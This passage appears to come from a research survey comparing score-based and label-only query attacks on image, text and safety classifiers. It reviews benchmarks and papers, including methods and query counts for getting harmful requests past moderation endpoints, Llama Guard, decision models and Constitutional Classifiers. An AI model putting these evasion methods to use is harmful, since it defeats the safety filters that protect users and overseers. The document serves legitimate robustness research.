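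*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements Square Attack, RayS and 27 other query-based attacks in one code base. Of the 29, 16 use scores and 13 use only hard labels. The attacks were run on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Square Attack performed best among the score-based random-search attacks, and RayS among the hard-label ones. Random search also beat slope estimation among untargeted hard-label attacks when the size of an attack was measured by its largest change to any pixel, which fits the reasoning behind RayS.

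The benchmark also shows that the score-based attack in the 2018 comparison is outdated. When Zheng and colleagues allowed pixels to change by 32 of 255 steps, the method Ilyas and colleagues used succeeded on 79% of pictures, the lowest rate of any score-based attack tested. All the others, including Square Attack, reached 100%. With a limit of a single step, Square Attack still succeeded on 31%. Because score-based attacks have improved, comparing a new hard-label attack with the 2018 figure of 11,550 queries makes the gap between hard-label and score-based attacks look smaller than it is.

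The current gap between score-based and hard-label attacks is hard to read from BlackboxBench, because its query-budget curves plot different quantities for the two groups. A score-based attack starts from the original image and tries to get a wrong label without exceeding a fixed distortion, so its curve shows the success rate as queries accumulate. A hard-label attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and reduces the distortion, so its curve shows the remaining distortion, with success held at 100%. The curves therefore don't show how many queries Square Attack saves over RayS at the same distortion.

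Scores probably save only a modest number of queries when any wrong label will do. Square Attack uses one query for each change it tries. RayS uses one for each failed attempt and roughly eleven for each improvement, and improvements become rarer as the search goes on. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, used 50 label queries to obtain each score. The modest saving is only inferred from how the two attacks work, though, and scores may also steer the search towards better changes.

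Two other findings from the benchmark complicate the comparison. The best attack in each group uses a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker runs privately, so some of its information comes from outside the classifier's replies. Some images also resist nearly every attack, with or without scores. These images tend to lie far from any decision boundary, and a median does not show them.

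### Choosing the wrong label

The most recent results come from *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that RayS works well when any wrong label will do but badly when the attacker needs a particular one. In the second case, the attacker has to find a direction that reaches the target class before they can start reducing the distortion, and in a problem with 1,000 classes most directions never reach it.

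GuidedRay gets its directions from a reference image that the network already assigns to the target class. It alters the reference by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours, then records only whether each pixel value in the original image has to go up or down to match the result. One query tests whether this direction reaches the target class. If it does, GuidedRay continues with the ordinary RayS search. If not, it alters the reference again. Varying the alterations helps because near-identical directions tend to fail together.

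The table shows success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The distortion limit is 0.03 for untargeted attacks and a much looser 0.2 for targeted ones.

| Goal and limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 10.3% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Untargeted, 0.03 | RayS | 47.9% | 67.6% | 88.4% | 93.4% |
| Untargeted, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 46.7% | 67.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% |
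| Targeted, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| Targeted, 0.2 | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay, the newest method, only matches RayS, which is six years old. HopSkipJump is probably stronger than its figures here indicate. Chen and colleagues reported a median distortion of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, which would mean success on more than half of their pictures at a limit of 0.03, rather than 19%. The two papers used different networks and pictures, but the discrepancy is large, and new attacks often look best in the papers that introduce them. RayS would still be well ahead if the older figure were right.

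The targeted results are much weaker, although the permitted distortion is nearly seven times as large. With one reference picture of the target class, GuidedRay found a direction that reached that class for only 42% of the pictures, even with up to 10,000 queries for this step alone. With 30 reference pictures, success at 5,000 queries rises from 40.2% to 77.4%.

The 0% for RayS conflicts with BlackboxBench, where RayS also led the random-search group in targeted attacks. Different query budgets or starting pictures could explain the discrepancy. Yuan and colleagues tried starting RayS from a reference picture on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, but this helped only a little.

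### How far the gap has narrowed

For untargeted attacks, scores can now save only a small number of queries. The hard-label attack RayS gets a wrong label within 1,000 queries on two-thirds of the ImageNet pictures, at a distortion of 0.03. A score-based attack could therefore save at most 1,000 queries on each of those pictures, worth $2.40 at Clarifai's 2018 price. It might still need only a few dozen queries where RayS needs several hundred. That difference could matter if blocked queries count against the attacker's account, because each block would then hurt the attacker far more than a fee of a fraction of a cent.

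Targeted attacks still need many queries when they see only labels. The score-based attack of 2018 typically needed 11,550 queries to reach a distortion of 0.05, whereas HopSkipJump's median distortion was still 0.091 after 20,000. If HopSkipJump's distortion kept falling at the rate seen between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, it would reach 0.05 after about 50,000, making the gap four- or fivefold, compared with more than 200-fold between all scores and labels alone in 2018. This extrapolation is crude, since the two experiments used different networks and the HopSkipJump runs stopped at 25,000 queries. It also compares a 2019 hard-label attack with a score-based method that later ones have improved on. The GuidedRay results don't establish the size of the gap, because Yuan and colleagues tested no score-based attack and allowed four times the distortion in their targeted ImageNet runs.

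Targeted and untargeted attacks are harder to tell apart when a safety classifier has only two outcomes, because "allow" is a target label but also the only alternative to "block". Yuan and colleagues have some evidence that the number of classes matters. They checked how often directions taken from pictures unrelated to the target class reached it anyway. This happened 0.5% of the time with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 3.6% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 21.5% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The pictures and networks also differed, so the number of classes may not be the whole explanation. Targeted attacks on ImageNet take so many queries because they must first find an input that gets the target label. The trend suggests that this step should be much easier against a filter that only allows or blocks.

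## How much do scores save when the input is text?

In two studies that gave score-based and hard-label attacks the same number of queries against the same text classifiers, the hard-label attacks usually succeeded more often. This is surprising because hard-label attacks on images, such as HopSkipJump, depend on tiny changes that words don't allow, so one would expect scores to matter more for text. An attacker who has scores can always ignore them and run a hard-label attack, so scores can't make the best available attack worse. The results mostly reflect how the usual score-based attacks on text use their queries when they have few, and what each study counts as a success.

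### A finite set of rewordings

Most of this research uses word substitution. For each word, the attacker has a list of near-synonyms, usually taken from word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together in a numerical space. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) allows up to 50 substitutes per word, while *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows four.

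With four substitutes per word, a 20-word sentence has 5^20 possible versions, or about 95 trillion, but only 80 differ from the original in exactly one word and 3,040 in exactly two. An attacker who sees only hard labels could try every one-word change in 80 queries. For a 200-word review, trying every one-word change takes 800 queries and every two-word change about 318,000.

The versions of a text closest to the original are few enough to count, but a single substitution can move the text a long way, either across the classifier's decision boundary or further from it.

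Some hard-label attacks on text use the image methods anyway. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, represent each word by its position in the vector space, estimate which direction in that space leads towards the boundary, and convert the result back into words. According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), such estimates can be inaccurate and take many queries.

Limiting the number of substitutions does not guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning, so researchers use indirect measures, such as the share of words changed, a similarity score from a separate neural network or the number of new grammatical errors. Some also ask people to label the altered texts.

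### Ranking words by the drop in score

TextFooler is a score-based attack that many later papers use for comparison. Like the score-based search in the eight-word example, it first ranks the words by how far the score drops when each one is removed. It then replaces words in that order, guided by the score, until the label changes. TextBugger, a related attack, first looks for important sentences and then for important words.

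The ranking takes one query per word before the attacker changes anything. Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler uses an average total of 110 queries on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews of about 20 words, and 733 on IMDB, whose reviews average 215 words.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) reduces the number of queries by removing whole sentences first and then testing single words only in the sentence that matters most. On IMDB reviews, against a compact neural network called DistilBERT, this cut the average successful attack from 425 queries to 362, or by about 15%. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 9%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 26% seems to be relative to an earlier method that repeatedly halves the text, which needed 484 queries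 in the same test.

The saving also depends on the target. On IMDB, it reached 28% against GPT-2, an older language model, with a higher success rate, but there was no saving against Llama 3. On Yelp reviews, sentence-first selection took more queries than word-by-word ranking against two of the five models. Better word selection therefore lets score-based attacks use somewhat fewer queries, but the saving is far smaller than the 50-fold differences in the early image results.

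Two other score-based attacks keep a population of altered texts instead of ranking words. A genetic algorithm (GA) uses the scores to pick the best texts and combines them to make the next generation. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) moves the population towards the best texts found so far.

### Searching with verdicts alone

An attacker without scores can't copy TextFooler directly, because replacing or removing one word usually leaves the label unchanged. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets around this by querying parts of the text. The classifier may label some sentences in a negative review positive on their own. The attacker combines these with only some of the negative sentences to get a shorter text that is still negative but probably closer to the boundary. A substitution that flips the shorter text is likely to help with the whole review too. This assumes that the sentences' contributions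 add up, as the word weights do in the toy classifier, but in a neural network they do so only roughly.

Saxena tested the attack on BERT, a Google language model that researchers often train as a classifier. The attack succeeded on 53% of MR sentences, using 190 queries on average, and on 65% of IMDB reviews, using 1,720. The partial texts made it much more effective on IMDB, where BERT's accuracy after the attack was 31% with them and 63% without them. The attack also succeeded on 78% of MR sentences against Google's commercial sentiment service, using about 127 queries each.

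This allows a rough estimate of what scores save an attacker who starts from the original text. Compared with the TextFooler averages above, TextDecepter needed about 1.7 times as many queries on MR and 2.3 times as many on IMDB. It also succeeded less often than TextFooler, whose success rates against BERT were about 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB, calculated from figures reported by Maheshwary and colleagues. These numbers come from three papers with different settings, so they support little more than the conclusion that such an attacker needs about twice as many queries without scores and succeeds less often.

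Maheshwary and colleagues reversed the direction of the search. Their attack first replaces up to 30% of the words, chosen at random, with synonyms until the label changes. It then makes the text more like the original by restoring words or finding closer synonyms, keeping only versions that still get the wrong label. The verdict-only search in the eight-word example did the same when it started from neutral words and put the original ones back.

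Against BERT, the restoring stage cut the share of changed words in IMDB reviews from 20.1% after the random start to 3.1% in the finished texts. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the share fell from 34.6% to 16.7%. These pairs are short, so each changed word makes up a larger share of the text.

Maheshwary and colleagues' finished hard-label attack beat TextFooler in most of the tests. On IMDB, it left BERT correct on 1.1% of reviews, against 13.6% for TextFooler, while changing half as many words. But they report no query counts, so these results don't show how many more queries the attack needed to make up for the lack of scores.

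### Learning which words matter

TextHacker, by Yu and colleagues, keeps the same order of search but also records which words matter. If swapping a word in a misclassified text brings back the correct label, the word that was removed was probably helping the attack. Over many queries, the attacker builds a ranking similar to the one TextFooler gets from scores. Yu and colleagues compared the two rankings on a few texts and found that they agreed on the most important words.

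TextHacker's record mainly reduced the number of words the attack changed. Against BERT on IMDB reviews with 2,000 queries, using the record cut the share of words changed from 6.2% to 3.4%, while the success rate rose only from 79.6% to 81.5%.

LBA, published in July 2026, uses earlier verdicts in a similar way, but the attacker also discards many altered texts before submitting them, because they resemble the original too little or change words that have rarely affected the label. This screening uses no queries. Guo and colleagues also let the attacker return to words it has already settled, whereas most earlier methods fix one word after another and so can get stuck with a poor combination. On MR, using the record of earlier verdicts raised the share of submitted texts that kept the wrong label from 22% to 29%.

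*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes back to starting from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, the attacker keeps its words, alters the others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. The count works like the substitute score that Ilyas and colleagues made from noisy copies of a picture, but it can be useful further from the boundary, because altering many words changes the text enough to flip some labels there. The attacker then replaces the group's words with synonyms.

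The groups help only modestly. When Liang and colleagues chose the words at random instead, the success rate against WordLSTM, an older and smaller network, fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Most of the texts that PivotAttack gets past the classifier seem fragile enough that the choice of words isn't critical.

PivotAttack was limited to 100 queries. Liang and colleagues tested it against eight models on five sets of reviews and questions, and against BERT on sentence pairs. On the reviews and questions, its success rate against BERT ranged from 9.7% on Yelp, with 1.0% of words changed, to 47.5% on MR, with 5.9% changed. On the sentence pairs, it was between 25.8% and 54.8%, with about 8% changed. The highest success rate was 93.5%, against the language model Qwen2.5 without task-specific training, on classifying Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Before the attack,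 that model had chosen the right topic out of ten for only 23.7% of the questions, so its correct answers were probably easy to change. After training on the task, it was right on 64.0%, and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2%. On Yelp, the attack succeeded against the trained model only 3.9% of the time.

The trained Qwen2.5 is the model in these studies most similar to a guard model such as Llama Guard. But classifying reviews is a different task from recognising harm, so the 3.9% does not predict the result for a guard model.

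### The same classifier and the same budget

In each row of the table below, both kinds of attack faced the same classifier with the same query budget. Each cell gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the average share of words changed in the successful texts. The score-based column shows the score-based attack that succeeded most often in that study. AG News consists of short news items on four topics, and MultiNLI is another set of sentence pairs. The classifier is BERT except in the last row, where it is WordCNN, another older and smaller network.

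| Texts | Query budget | Best score-based attack | Hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2,000 | PSO, 74.4% (10.7%) | TextHacker, 73.1% (11.4%) |
| AG News | 2,000 | PSO, 45.8% (12.1%) | TextHacker, 63.2% (11.9%) |
| Yahoo Answers | 2,000 | PSO, 64.7% (6.6%) | TextHacker, 87.2% (6.3%) |
| Yelp | 2,000 | PSO, 47.9% (7.5%) | TextHacker, 63.2% (6.7%) |
| IMDB | 2,000 | PSO, 60.3% (3.7%) | TextHacker, 81.5% (3.4%) |
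| SNLI | 500 | PSO, 70.7% (15.0%) | TextHacker, 70.3% (15.0%) |
| MultiNLI | 500 | PSO, 72.0% (12.9%) | TextHacker, 68.3% (12.8%) |
| MR | 50 | TextBugger, 32.6% (10.2%) | LBA, 90.7% (14.0%) |
| MR | 150 | TextFooler, 73.2% (14.9%) | LBA, 94.6% (12.1%) |
| AG News | 100 | TextBugger, 23.9% (7.6%) | LBA, 78.0% (14.3%) |
| AG News | 300 | TextBugger, 56.8% (16.8%) | LBA, 87.7% (12.7%) |
| Yelp | 200 | TextBugger, 38.4% (8.8%) | LBA, 97.1% (8.2%) |
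| Yelp | 600 | TextFooler, 80.1% (8.3%) | LBA, 99.6% (6.6%) |
| IMDB | 400 | TextBugger, 44.8% (4.7%) | LBA, 87.3% (4.2%) |
| IMDB | 1,000 | TextBugger, 76.1% (7.7%) | LBA, 93.3% (3.7%) |
| AG News | 300 | TextFooler, 89.2% (14.5%) | LBA, 88.3% (12.6%) |

The TextHacker rows come from Yu and colleagues, who used 1,000 texts from each collection and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. The LBA rows come from Guo and colleagues, who used 500 texts from each and do not state a limit on changed words.

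Yu and colleagues also attacked WordCNN and WordLSTM. Across the three classifiers, TextHacker beat PSO in 12 of 15 comparisons on reviews, news and questions, and beat GA in all 15. Its three losses to PSO were on MR and AG News, which have the shortest texts. PSO also won every comparison on sentence pairs, by small margins. Guo and colleagues made 36 comparisons across the same three classifiers, and a score-based attack won only one, in the last row of the table.

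### Why the attacks without scores come out ahead

Population size partly explains the results of the 2,000-query tests. GA and PSO commonly keep 30 altered texts at a time, so each round uses at least 30 queries, and 2,000 queries allow fewer than 70 rounds. When Yu and colleagues reduced the population to four on IMDB, GA's success rate rose from 35.5% to 88.2%, above TextHacker's 81.5%. But GA then changed 9.4% of the words on average, compared with 3.4% for TextHacker. With 30 texts, GA also changed 3.4% of the words but succeeded less than half as often as TextHacker.

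For their main comparison, Yu and colleagues adjusted the population sizes to suit the score-based attacks, and GA reached a 50.9% success rate with 5.0% of words changed. Which attack has the higher success rate therefore depends on the population size the experimenter picks. If the share of words changed counts too, TextHacker does better than either version of GA.

The larger gaps in the LBA rows have a different cause. As in the image benchmark, the score-based attack starts from the original input, and the hard-label attack starts from one that is already misclassified. If TextFooler's budget runs out one word too early, it fails, whereas a hard-label attack that works by restoring original words still succeeds, although its text may be heavily altered.

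Guo and colleagues based their query budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler uses. The smallest budget is about half that average, and the largest is 1.2 to 1.5 times it. At the smallest budget on MR, ranking the words alone takes about 20 of the 50 queries. The score-based attacks narrow the gap in success rate as the budget grows. On MR, the gap falls from 58 percentage points at 50 queries to 21 at 150, and on IMDB it falls from about 43 points at 400 queries to 17 at 1,000.

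All the hard-label attacks in that study start from the same random substitutions, so Guo and colleagues report one success rate for them all. The 90.7% on MR therefore measures how often random synonyms change BERT's label within 50 queries, not the quality of LBA's search. The search can be judged only by the share of words changed, which was 14.0% for LBA and 31.0% for the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues with the same start and budget.

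An attacker with scores could begin with the same random start and then use the scores to choose which words to restore. Neither study tested this. Such a test would be the fairest measure of how much scores help on text, because the two attackers would differ only in the feedback they get.

The average shares of words changed are also hard to compare, since each covers only the texts on which that attack succeeded. At the smallest IMDB budget, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words and LBA 4.2%, but TextFooler succeeded on only 40% of the reviews, presumably the easy ones. Guo and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their quality comparison when those attacks have far lower success rates than the others.

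### What counts as a success

The limit on how much an attack may change a text affects its success rate more than the choice of method does. Both 2026 papers report results for LeapAttack against BERT on MR with 100 queries. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6% with 17.0% of the words changed. Liang and colleagues report 37.6% with 5.0% changed, which is about one word in an 18-word sentence. Liang and colleagues' own method skips texts with too many changes, and if they held the other attacks to a similar limit, that would probably explain most of the difference.

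The same point also allows a comparison of PivotAttack with TextFooler, although the results come from different papers. On MR with 100 queries, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 51.9% of sentences and changed 13.9% of the words. PivotAttack, which doesn't use scores, succeeded on 47.5% and changed 5.9%. Both attacks start from the original text, so the random start doesn't explain the result. The two papers may have trained BERT differently, but the comparison doesn't suggest that scores save many queries on short reviews.

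Whether the altered texts keep their meaning matters more to someone trying to get a harmful text past a filter. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each collection. For LBA, the volunteers agreed with the original label on 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR sentences. For the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, they agreed on 64.4% and 62.8%. Maheshwary and colleagues' own paper, which gave no query limit, reported 96% agreement on IMDB reviews. A tight query budget seems to have stopped the attack before it finished repairing the texts.

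Some of the disagreement would occur with unaltered reviews too, because people don't always agree on sentiment. A check using the language model GPT-4o accounts for this by also judging the original text. GPT-4o gave the expected label to 91.5% of the original MR sentences and to 66.2% of those that LBA had altered with 50 queries. On IMDB the drop was small, from 93.3% to 91.9%.

If we count only the texts that volunteers still read correctly, LBA's success rate falls from 93.6% to about 66% on MR with 100 queries, and from 88.8% to about 80% on IMDB with 700 queries. With the same budgets, the best score-based attack reached 58.9% on MR and 69.8% on IMDB, but Guo and colleagues' volunteers didn't provide a similar correction for those rates. Hard-label attacks therefore probably still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the raw rates suggest.

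The two kinds of attack would also differ in the share of their queries that a filter blocks. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so a filter would block nearly every query before the last. A hard-label attack that starts from a text the filter allows would have some of its queries allowed. In LBA's test on MR, 29% of the submitted candidates kept the wrong label, so a filter would have blocked about seven in ten. None of these studies measured blocked queries, but counting them would make score-based attacks like TextFooler look somewhat worse.

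### Reviews, news and fixed lists

The texts in these comparisons were harmless reviews, news items, questions and sentence pairs, and the classifiers judged sentiment, topic or logical relation. Sentiment can depend on one adjective, and a slightly wrong synonym may flip it. It's less clear that a near-synonym can hide the aim of a harmful request, since much of the harm may lie in the request as a whole.

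Most of the classifiers were also old or small. Guo and colleagues attacked three chat models, using their smallest query budgets. On MR with 50 queries, the random start changed the label on 89.6% of sentences for Llama 2, 96.6% for Vicuna and 71.7% for a version of GPT-4o. On Yelp with 200 queries, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. The texts for GPT-4o still had about 20% of their words changed after LBA's repairs. These tests included no score-based attacks, so they don't show how much scores would help against larger models.

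Experiments that use fixed synonym lists may also understate how much scores help. An attacker who paraphrases whole sentences with a language model isn't limited to four or 50 substitutes per word, and could use scores to decide which blocked paraphrases to develop further. None of the studies in the table tests this kind of search, although it may be closer to how someone would attack a safety classifier today.

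## What has been measured on safety classifiers themselves?

Researchers seem to have run the same search against the same safety judge with and without access to its probabilities only once. The success rate was about the same either way, but the test allowed at most eight queries per request. The larger attacks on safety classifiers each used only one kind of feedback and needed from 17 to about 800,000 queries.

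### Attacks that used scores

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) attacked text-moderation-007, the model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint at the time. They left each harmful text unchanged and used the endpoint's scores to find a short addition that stopped the endpoint from flagging it.

In the hardest version, Hayase and colleagues needed a single addition that worked on any text. They developed it on 20 short harmful texts and tested it on 554 others. With a 20-token addition, 99.2% of the unseen texts went unflagged after 2,000 requests to the endpoint. With a five-token addition, 94.8% went unflagged after 40,000 requests.

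These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because the endpoint missed 197 of the 574 texts, about a third, before any attack. If it would also have missed a third of the unseen texts, the longer addition worked on about 98.8% of those it would otherwise have flagged, so the correction is small. The correction is larger when the search works on one text at a time. In that case, 320 scored versions of a text were enough for 83.8% of texts to pass with five tokens and 91.4% with 20. Excluding texts that would have passed without an attack, these rates fall to about 75% and 87%.

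Hayase and colleagues ran the same one-text search on the original Llama Guard. After 320 queries, it succeeded on 59% of texts with five tokens and 87% with 20 tokens, and the gap with OpenAI's endpoint narrowed as the search continued. These rates may include texts that Llama Guard would have missed without an attack.

The additions were mostly random-looking tokens. Hayase and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text would catch them, so the rates apply to a classifier used without such a filter. The endpoint's scores varied slightly between identical calls, but not enough to disrupt the search. Over 1,000 calls, one text's scores had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0004.

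These results are now historical, because OpenAI ended access to its older text-moderation models in October 2025. It recommends omni-moderation instead, which still returns scores. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new model did 42% better than text-moderation-007 on an internal test covering 40 languages. That test measured accuracy, which is little evidence of how well the model resists an attacker's search.

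Llama Guard has changed too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares guard models with human judgements on 200 jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. The original Llama Guard matched the majority human judgement on 72.0% of them. Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on a newer language model, matched it on 87.7%. The 2024 attack therefore succeeded against a classifier that was fairly weak even on texts nobody had optimised against it. By January 2026 researchers were using Llama Guard 3 and 4 to judge chatbot answers, as in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety* (2026).

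### Decision models

Recent score-based tests have mostly used decision models, which choose from a list of answers the caller provides and return a probability for each. If the answers are "harmful" and "harmless", such a model works as a safety classifier. The best-known decision model is Jev, from TypeSafe AI.

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven decision models, including two versions of Jev. They work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor, and the software company Anaconda, so they have some commercial interest in showing that such models are vulnerable. They added to each of 240 texts to try to make the model choose each wrong answer in turn, which gave 990 tests per model. The search had access to the model's answer and all the probabilities, with up to 256 queries per test.

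The search succeeded on 31.6% of the tests that the newer Jev had first answered correctly, and on 99.4% of those for GLiNER2.5, a small open model. Successful searches took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost at most about two cents each. These medians exclude failed searches. About two-thirds of the searches failed for the newer Jev, so its average number of queries per success, including those used in failed searches, must be a good deal higher than its median.

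Only 45 of the 990 tests involved safety, with 30 about whether a message was an attack and 15 about whether a comment was toxic. The rest covered subjects such as customer complaints, contract clauses and software bugs. Thirty texts, half of them comments and half contract excerpts, had only two possible answers, which makes them a closer match to a filter that allows or blocks. The search changed the newer Jev's answer on 8 of these 30 texts, and changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on 27 of the 28 it had initially got right.

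Fixed texts submitted once succeeded on 6.3% to 33.1% of tests, depending on the model. The search raised these rates three- to eightfold, but it also used many more queries and tailored its text to each case. Birur and colleagues say that isolating the effect of the probabilities would require a search with only the answers and the same query limit, which they didn't run.

The results offer indirect evidence about the value of confidence scores. In some cases, the attacker's chosen answer started with a probability below 0.01 while another had at least 0.99, so the reported probabilities gave little sign of progress. Attacks in these cases succeeded 26% of the time on the older Jev, compared with 62% when the probabilities were more informative. The corresponding rates were 11% and 60% on a model called strands-2B, and 88% and 89% on gpt-6-luna. Part of the difference probably has nothing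 to do with feedback, since a model that gives an answer 99% probability is harder to move whatever the attacker can see.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, also gave the attacker Jev's probabilities, with a limit of 64 to 1,024 queries depending on the type of attack. In a sample of 465 tests, the search changed 43.2% of the answers, compared with 13.1% for a single attempt. Repeating an unchanged request altered Jev's correct answers only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of these changes. But the search again had both feedback and more attempts, and most of its gain could come from trying more texts.

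### Attacks that used only verdicts

The most important result for attacks that see only the classifier's verdict comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI developers' safeguards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that one bit per query, flagged or not flagged, was enough to defeat two strong deployed classifiers. The attacks took about 660,000 queries for one classifier and 800,000 for the other, and cost a few hundred dollars each.

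AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans. On a standard account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. The cost of a few hundred dollars therefore leaves out most of what an outsider would need to carry out the attack.

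AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI before publication and withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the method. Both companies have developed measures against this particular attack and are still working with AISI to test their defences. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the attack still got 92% to 100% of test queries past the latest deployed Constitutional Classifier. The test used 25 harmful prompts and measured only whether the classifier blocked them, so it doesn't show how well bans or monitoring across many queries would work.

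### Why the query counts can't be divided

AISI's 660,000 queries are about ten times the roughly 64,000 texts that Hayase and colleagues had scored in the 2024 attack, which suggests that a search with scores needs about a tenth as many queries. The 2024 attack took only 2,000 requests, but each request to OpenAI's endpoint could carry 32 texts, and Hayase and colleagues filled the batches. Dividing AISI's queries by requests instead of texts would inflate the ratio to 330.

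The 2024 results also vary widely. With a five-token addition, the search took 40,000 requests, or about 1.3 million texts, which is more than AISI needed against either classifier. The classifier and the feedback were the same as with 20 tokens, so the length of the addition alone changed the number of queries 20-fold. A ratio between two unrelated attacks therefore can't show what scores contribute.

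| Study | Target | Feedback | Queries | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayase and colleagues | OpenAI's 2024 endpoint | Scores | About 64,000 texts in 2,000 requests | One addition gets unseen texts past every flag |
| Hayase and colleagues | Original Llama Guard | Scores | 320 per text | One particular text passes |
| Birur and colleagues | Seven decision models | Probabilities | Median 17 to 72 per success | The model picks one chosen wrong answer |
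| Davies and colleagues | Two classifiers deployed in 2026 | Verdicts | About 660,000 and 800,000 | A chatbot gives detailed answers to unseen harmful questions |

The targets differ greatly in strength. The 2024 endpoint missed a third of the harmful texts with no attack, while Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of attempts by human testers, with only one fully successful attack. Attacking a stronger classifier would take more queries whatever feedback it gave, so the difference in strength makes scores look more valuable than they are. Attack methods also improved between 2024 and 2026, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect, so there's no way to correct for them.

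The studies also had different goals. Hayase and colleagues counted a text as a success if the endpoint didn't flag it. AISI graded the chatbot's answers for specific technical details, so its attack had to get past the classifier and still leave a request that the chatbot could answer usefully. In the decision-model study, 17 to 72 queries produced one wrong answer on one text, and the next text needed a new search. The addition that AISI found also worked on harmful questions it had not used during the search, so one search could serve many requests.

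Attacks on two classifiers of similar accuracy can need very different numbers of queries, depending on how far the blocked texts lie from the threshold. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) describes a decision model that rarely blocked with high confidence. Across 338 correct blocks, its median probability for "block" was 0.57, with a threshold of 0.5. In a test on jailbreaks, attacks reversed 55% of the decisions closest to the threshold and none of those furthest away. Birur and colleagues found a similar pattern for Jev, where attack success fell from 62% to 21% as the model's initial lead for the right answer grew. For gpt-6-luna, attack success stayed between 84% and 92% regardless of the lead.

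### The same judge with and without probabilities

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test in which only the feedback differs. The paper tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as judges of whether a request to a chatbot was harmful. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request sought help with violence or crime, and rated the severity of the possible harm. Fixed thresholds then turned the answers into one of four actions: pass, review by a person, block, or send to a support service if the user seemed at risk of self-harm.

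Before the attack, each judge blocked 79 of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Jev also blocked 27 of 100 harmless requests, and GPT-6 Astra blocked 15. For each judge, Li and colleagues took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and ran a search with at most eight queries per request. Each search tried changes from the same set of nine and kept those that helped.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the attacker saw the probability that the request was harmful and kept any change that lowered it. In the second, the attacker combined all five answers into a single measure of distance from the threshold. In the third, the attacker saw only the action and kept only changes that made it less severe.

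| Judge | Harm probability | All five answers | Action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The probabilities didn't make the search more successful. On GPT-6 Astra, the attacker who saw only the action did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Against Jev, successful searches took a median of four queries with the harm probability and six without it, but each median comes from only four or five successes.

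With so few successes, the test could easily miss a real difference. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 21% for 5 successes out of 50, and about 3% to 19% for 4 out of 50. If seeing probabilities had doubled the success rate on Jev from 8% to 16%, the test would probably not have shown it.

The small set of changes also limits how much the feedback could help. With nine changes and eight queries, an attacker can try nearly all of them once, whatever the judge returns. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev had stopped were within 0.2 of the threshold, so most of the 50 started further away. If none of the available changes can move a request that far, knowing which one moved it most doesn't help. In the image and text experiments, the attacker chose from millions of possible changes or more, so a score could do much more to guide the choice.

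The action-only attacker in this test also saw more than a hard label, because a change from block to review reveals progress, as a severity band does. The test therefore compares probabilities with feedback that falls between a score and a hard label.

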